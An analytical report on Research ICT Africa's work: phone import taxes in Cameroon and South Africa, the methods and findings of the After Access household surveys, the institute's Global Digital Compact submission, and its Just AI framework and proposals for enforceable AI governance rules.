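Cameroon has made more progress in taxing phones. Its Ministry of Finance estimated that the country imported nearly 4 million phones a year and could collect 13 billion francs from them, but was failing to collect nearly 12 billion of that. The 13 billion figure is consistent with a 33% duty on phones worth an average of 10,000 francs. In April 2026 customs began checking each phone's unique identification number so that networks can refuse phones with unpaid duty, which is set at 33.3%. By late April importers had declared more than 51,000 devices and paid over 200 million francs, according to ITWeb Africa's *Cameroon blocks undeclared mobile devices*. That is about 3,900 francs per device, and less than a fifth of the monthly revenue needed to reach 13 billion a year. Full blocking still depended on technical upgrades.

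The March brief opposed flat rates like this one. It called for lower duties on basic smartphones and rates that rise with the phone's value. It cited South Africa as an example of the problem, saying an importer there paid about 34% of a smartphone's value in tax.

That figure is probably too high. It is the sum of a 9% luxury duty, 15% VAT and a 10% "mark up" on goods from outside the Southern African customs union. Such a mark-up normally increases the value on which VAT is calculated, and the importer does not pay the 10% itself. On a R1,000 phone, the duty would then be R90 and the VAT R178.50 (15% of R1,190), for a total of R268.50, or about 27%.

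In April 2025 South Africa dropped the luxury duty on smartphones priced at R2,500 or less and kept it at 9% on more expensive ones. This would reduce the tax on the same R1,000 phone from R268.50 to R165. Ahmed, Chinembiri and Govan-Vassen proposed a rising scale. The two rates are a crude version of it, and a phone just above the limit still incurs the full duty, but the relief goes to the cheap phones they were most concerned about.

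## Surveys and collective positions on data and AI

RIA runs the After Access surveys to find out who in Africa has a phone, who uses the internet and what keeps everyone else offline. Interviewers visit people at home because operators' records contain little about people who are not customers. Govan-Vassen coordinated the surveys, according to her RIA profile, which does not specify the rounds or her exact role. She joined in 2019, so the profile presumably refers to the 2022–23 round and perhaps the one under way in 2026.

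### How the surveys work

RIA began surveying ICT use in 2004. Its surveys covered ten countries in 2017–18 and seven in 2022–23: Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda. The Gates Foundation paid for the later round, according to Research ICT Africa's *After Access 2022 survey*.

*Household and Individual ICT Access and Usage Survey 2017-2018* (2019) describes Research ICT Africa's sampling method. RIA uses the small enumeration areas into which a national census divides a country. It samples urban and rural areas separately, and an area with twice as many households is twice as likely to be chosen. Fieldworkers list every household and business in each chosen area, and RIA randomly picks 24 households and 10 businesses from the list. In each household, the interviewer questions one randomly chosen person aged 15 or over, who may be a visitor staying the night.

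Within urban areas, and within rural areas, the first two stages give every household about the same chance of selection. An area with *N* households has a chance of selection proportional to *N*, and each household in it then has a chance of 24/*N*, so the *N* cancels out. Individuals' chances still differ because, once their household is selected, someone who lives alone is certain to be interviewed, while someone in a household of four adults has one chance in four. RIA corrects for this by weighting each answer by the inverse of the person's chance of selection, so the answer from the larger household counts four times as much.

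In 2022–23 RIA interviewed people in at least 1,000 households per country, and at least 499 businesses with up to ten employees. The questionnaire covers income, phones, mobile money, internet use and social media, with separate questions for people who don't use them. For 2022 RIA added questions about digital identification, work through online platforms, and whether people could move work, school and shopping online during lockdowns. DataFirst, a data service at the University of Cape Town, hosts the 2017–18 data with the questionnaires and technical documents, according to Research ICT Africa's *After Access Survey 2018 data*.

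### What coordination involves

Gillwald and Mothobi (2019), in *After Access 2018*, called the survey a "mammoth logistical project", and RIA's account of the 2017–18 fieldwork supports this description. Govan-Vassen had not yet joined RIA, but whoever coordinates a later round also has to manage partners in each country, maps from statistics offices, training, equipment and constant checks on the data.

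In South Africa, Research ICT Africa (RIA) had planned two days for each enumeration area. The average area took three to four days, and fieldwork took 14 weeks instead of ten. Fieldworkers faced so much racism in wealthy, mostly white neighbourhoods that RIA worried about their safety, and very few people there agreed to take part. In Senegal, a resident reported a supervisor for taking photographs that the survey required. The police confiscated the maps and stopped fieldwork across the country.

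The problems were worse in Uganda, where almost every household was recorded as at home and almost every randomly chosen person as available, which is hard to believe. Names that interviewers should have typed twice matched down to stray spaces, as if someone had pasted them. RIA sent the teams back to check all 1,529 household interviews. They confirmed 1,084, dropped 445 and added 335 replacements, for a final sample of 1,419. The fieldworkers had also listed only 5,853 households in areas where the census had 8,908, and RIA never fully explained the difference.

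### What the surveys found

In Uganda, 22% of adults were online in 2022, up from 8% in 2018, according to Research ICT Africa's *Digital Africa post the pandemic* (2025), one of a series of country reports. About 68% owned a mobile phone, but only 16% owned a smartphone. The report's suggested citation lists only RIA as the author, with no individuals named.

RIA's 2018 figure of 8% is far below the 47% of Ugandans that CIPESA reported were online before the social media tax. Subscription counts run high because one person can have several SIM cards, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference. The tax also took effect midway through RIA's fieldwork, and both that and the sampling problems are reasons to treat the 2018 figure cautiously. The finding that most Ugandan adults were still offline in 2022 is much more reliable, since even a large error would not change it.

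Research ICT Africa (RIA) found that internet access in Kenya had doubled since 2018. The gender gap fell from 36% to 23% over the same period, according to RIA's slides in *After Access 2022-2023* (2024), from the internet governance school AfriSIG. In its report on Nigeria, RIA found that more than two-thirds of adults had no smartphone.

RIA evidently calculates gender gaps in internet use by dividing the difference between men's and women's rates by the women's rate, because some of its gaps exceed 100%. A gap of 23% therefore means that men were 23% more likely than women to be online. RIA's earlier study of Rwanda divided by the men's rate, and its gap of 62% would be about 160% on the newer measure. The slides also give Ethiopia a gap of 0% in 2018, but RIA did not survey Ethiopia in that round, so the zero presumably means missing data. Uganda's reported gap rose from 29% to 57%,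 but the real change may have been small, because the earlier figure rests on only about 114 internet users (8% of 1,419 people), too few to measure the gap precisely.

Data costs were the main limit on internet use for people already online in all seven countries. Among people who were offline in South Africa, Nigeria and Ethiopia, the most common obstacle was not knowing how to use the internet. This complicates the case for cheaper data that Govan-Vassen made in 2021, because lower prices would help people already online more directly than those offline.

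The 2026 round covers Kenya and Rwanda and adds questions on how often people use AI, what they use it for, how competent they think they are with it, and whether they expect it to displace jobs. Research ICT Africa's *After Access surveys* (2026) reported in June that interviewers had finished in Kenya and were still working in Rwanda, with the data to follow later in the year. Self-assessed competence is a weak measure of skill, but national samples should show how many people use AI, including in places where few are online.

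### The submission on the Global Digital Compact

The Global Digital Compact is the United Nations agreement of September 2024 on digital cooperation, including data and AI governance. Research ICT Africa (RIA) answered the UN's call for input with a long paper on what a just compact for Africa would look like, after publishing a draft for comment and holding a webinar. RIA lists 15 people who prepared the paper, including Govan-Vassen. The paper does not show which parts are hers and presents its views as RIA's.

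Only the passage on tax has a visible connection to work published under her name. In it, RIA asked for an end to excise taxes on social media and mobile money, and linked to the March 2021 brief she co-wrote. It also repeated the poorly supported claim that Uganda's tax had reduced government revenue. The link does not prove that she wrote the passage, since anyone writing for RIA could have cited its research.

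RIA's starting point was a "digital inequality paradox", in which inequality grows as more people get online. When phones carried only calls and texts, the main divide was between people with and without one. The internet adds a divide between people with fast, permanent connections, who can work or sell online, and people who buy a few megabytes at a time. RIA pointed to South Africa, where women were almost as likely as men to be online in 2022 but men led in nine of 12 types of use. This is good evidence that access alone does not bring equality, but establishing that inequality is growing would require comparing the same uses over several years.

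RIA's most concrete request was for a digital statistics fund that governments could apply to, financed by 1% of internet domain name registration fees in every country. Brazil already uses domain fees to pay for its ICT surveys. RIA argued that developing countries have almost no dedicated money for such surveys, and that people who are offline leave little trace in companies' data, so policy follows the needs of those already connected. RIA has an interest in this funding because it runs surveys on donors' money, but the shortage is real. The Compact calls for more financing for data and statistics, as Policy Innovation Lab notes, but it does not include a levy on domain names.

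RIA argued that privacy law protects individuals but mostly misses harms to groups, and that it does not settle who profits when a company combines millions of people's data. RIA supported four rights: to benefit from one's data and avoid economic harm, to access the data, to be represented appropriately in data, and to take part in governing them. It also held that workers on digital platforms should be able to take their work records to a competitor, so that a driver with years of good ratings could change apps without starting over.

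The right to representation includes a right to stay out of the data. This is in tension with RIA's complaint that poor people are invisible in data and that automated systems discriminate against them as a result. The two are compatible if people can choose, but a community in which many people opt out will still be badly represented. In the adopted text of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, governments committed to "responsible, equitable and interoperable data governance approaches". The word "equitable" is close to RIA's aim, but the commitment does not give a driver a claim against a platform.

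RIA was concerned that foreign companies dominate the African AI market with systems trained mainly on foreign data, which may work badly or discriminate in local conditions. Africans do low-paid work labelling data and moderating content for those companies. RIA asked for infrastructure, open data, training, and more women in decisions about AI. It acknowledged that, without further rules, powerful companies are best placed to exploit open data.

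RIA also wanted the few corporations driving AI development to answer to public authorities for present and future risks. In the Compact, governments undertook to "promote transparency, accountability and robust human oversight", according to ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, and to set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. These commitments do not oblige companies to report to a regulator. Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* describes how successive drafts became vaguer to secure agreement. Similarities between the final text and RIA's requests are not evidence that RIA influenced it, because many other organisations also took part in the consultation.

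The Dialogue has at least given RIA another place to make its case. RIA says Chetty delivered a statement there in July 2026.

### From data justice to AI

Researchers at Cardiff and Tilburg universities did much of the early work on data justice. According to the *Advancing data justice research and practice interim report*, they thought data ethics focused too much on individual privacy and fair algorithms and too little on power and inequality. RIA has since made data justice part of a broader approach to AI, which Pria Chetty and Araba Sey set out in October 2025, shortly before Govan-Vassen succeeded Sey as deputy director.

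Chetty and Sey's *RIA Just AI Framework of Inquiry* proposes nine lines of inquiry for judging AI systems and policies, including structural inequality, data justice, democratic governance and environmental sustainability. For a medical AI system trained on African patients' records, data justice concerns whether those patients share in the benefits. The framework also covers the pay of the people who labelled the records, the system's environmental impact, and the public's say in how hospitals use it.

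Chetty and Sey prefer justice to ethics as the basis for AI governance because, in RIA's view, existing ethical frameworks are largely self-regulatory and designed for rich countries. Chetty told Gentech News that justice also requires "redress of historical harms and inequities". This is the main disagreement with a narrower approach to AI fairness. A system could be equally accurate for every group and still be unjust by Chetty's standard if all the profit went abroad.

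Dube (2026), in *Governing AI-enabled surveillance in Africa*, applied the framework to cameras, biometric tracking and predictive policing. When police use an algorithm to choose whom to watch, a court has to consider whether the tool is accurate and unbiased as well as whether there are grounds for suspicion. Yet people often have no independent body to complain to. Dube, a fellow of RIA's Just AI project, called for stronger oversight by courts, parliaments, data protection authorities and technical auditors, among others. For Dube, data justice means that people have reasonable control over information about them. They can't exercise that control themselves under covert surveillance because they don't know anyone is watching, so they depend mostly on independent oversight.

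Govan-Vassen appears not to have discussed AI or data justice in any signed article, talk or interview. She was not on the scientific committee of Research ICT Africa's *2026 Just AI Conference*, though six of her colleagues were, including her co-author Mpho Moyo. Chetty, Sey, Dube and others made the arguments for Just AI under their own names.

### Turning justice into rules

A regulator can check whether a company has kept records or whether its system makes more errors for women than for men. Checking whether the company has redressed historical harms is much harder, and people who agree that it should may disagree about what it owes and to whom. Researchers can work with such questions, and RIA has published eighteen conference papers that apply the framework, but an enforceable rule needs a test that a court can use and someone with the authority to apply it.

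In *Governance beyond ethics* (2026), Research ICT Africa's own fellows acknowledge that justice is difficult to enforce while it remains external to AI systems, and call for binding legal instruments. They also want the law to require traceability, so that people can find the cause of a harm and who is liable for it. Developers can readily log which system made a decision and what information it used, but explaining why a large model produced a particular answer is harder. Traceability is therefore more promising for establishing who is responsible than for finding the cause.

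Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026) proposes that the law treat the use of an algorithm for a public function, such as allocating welfare, as "administrative action". The decision would then have to be lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair. Courts already apply these standards to officials, so a person who lost a grant could challenge the decision without first having to define justice in AI.

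This rule works well for governments but less well for much of what Chetty and Sey care about. RIA counts access to credit as a public function, but a private bank's loan decision is not ordinarily administrative action. The rule would also do little for a content moderator working for a foreign company. RIA's other proposals go further, requiring impact assessments that draw on local knowledge and creating citizen-led councils with legal power to suspend harmful systems and order changes. RIA does not specify who would appoint the councils or how much harm would justify a suspension, both of which matter a great deal if the system pays people's welfare grants.
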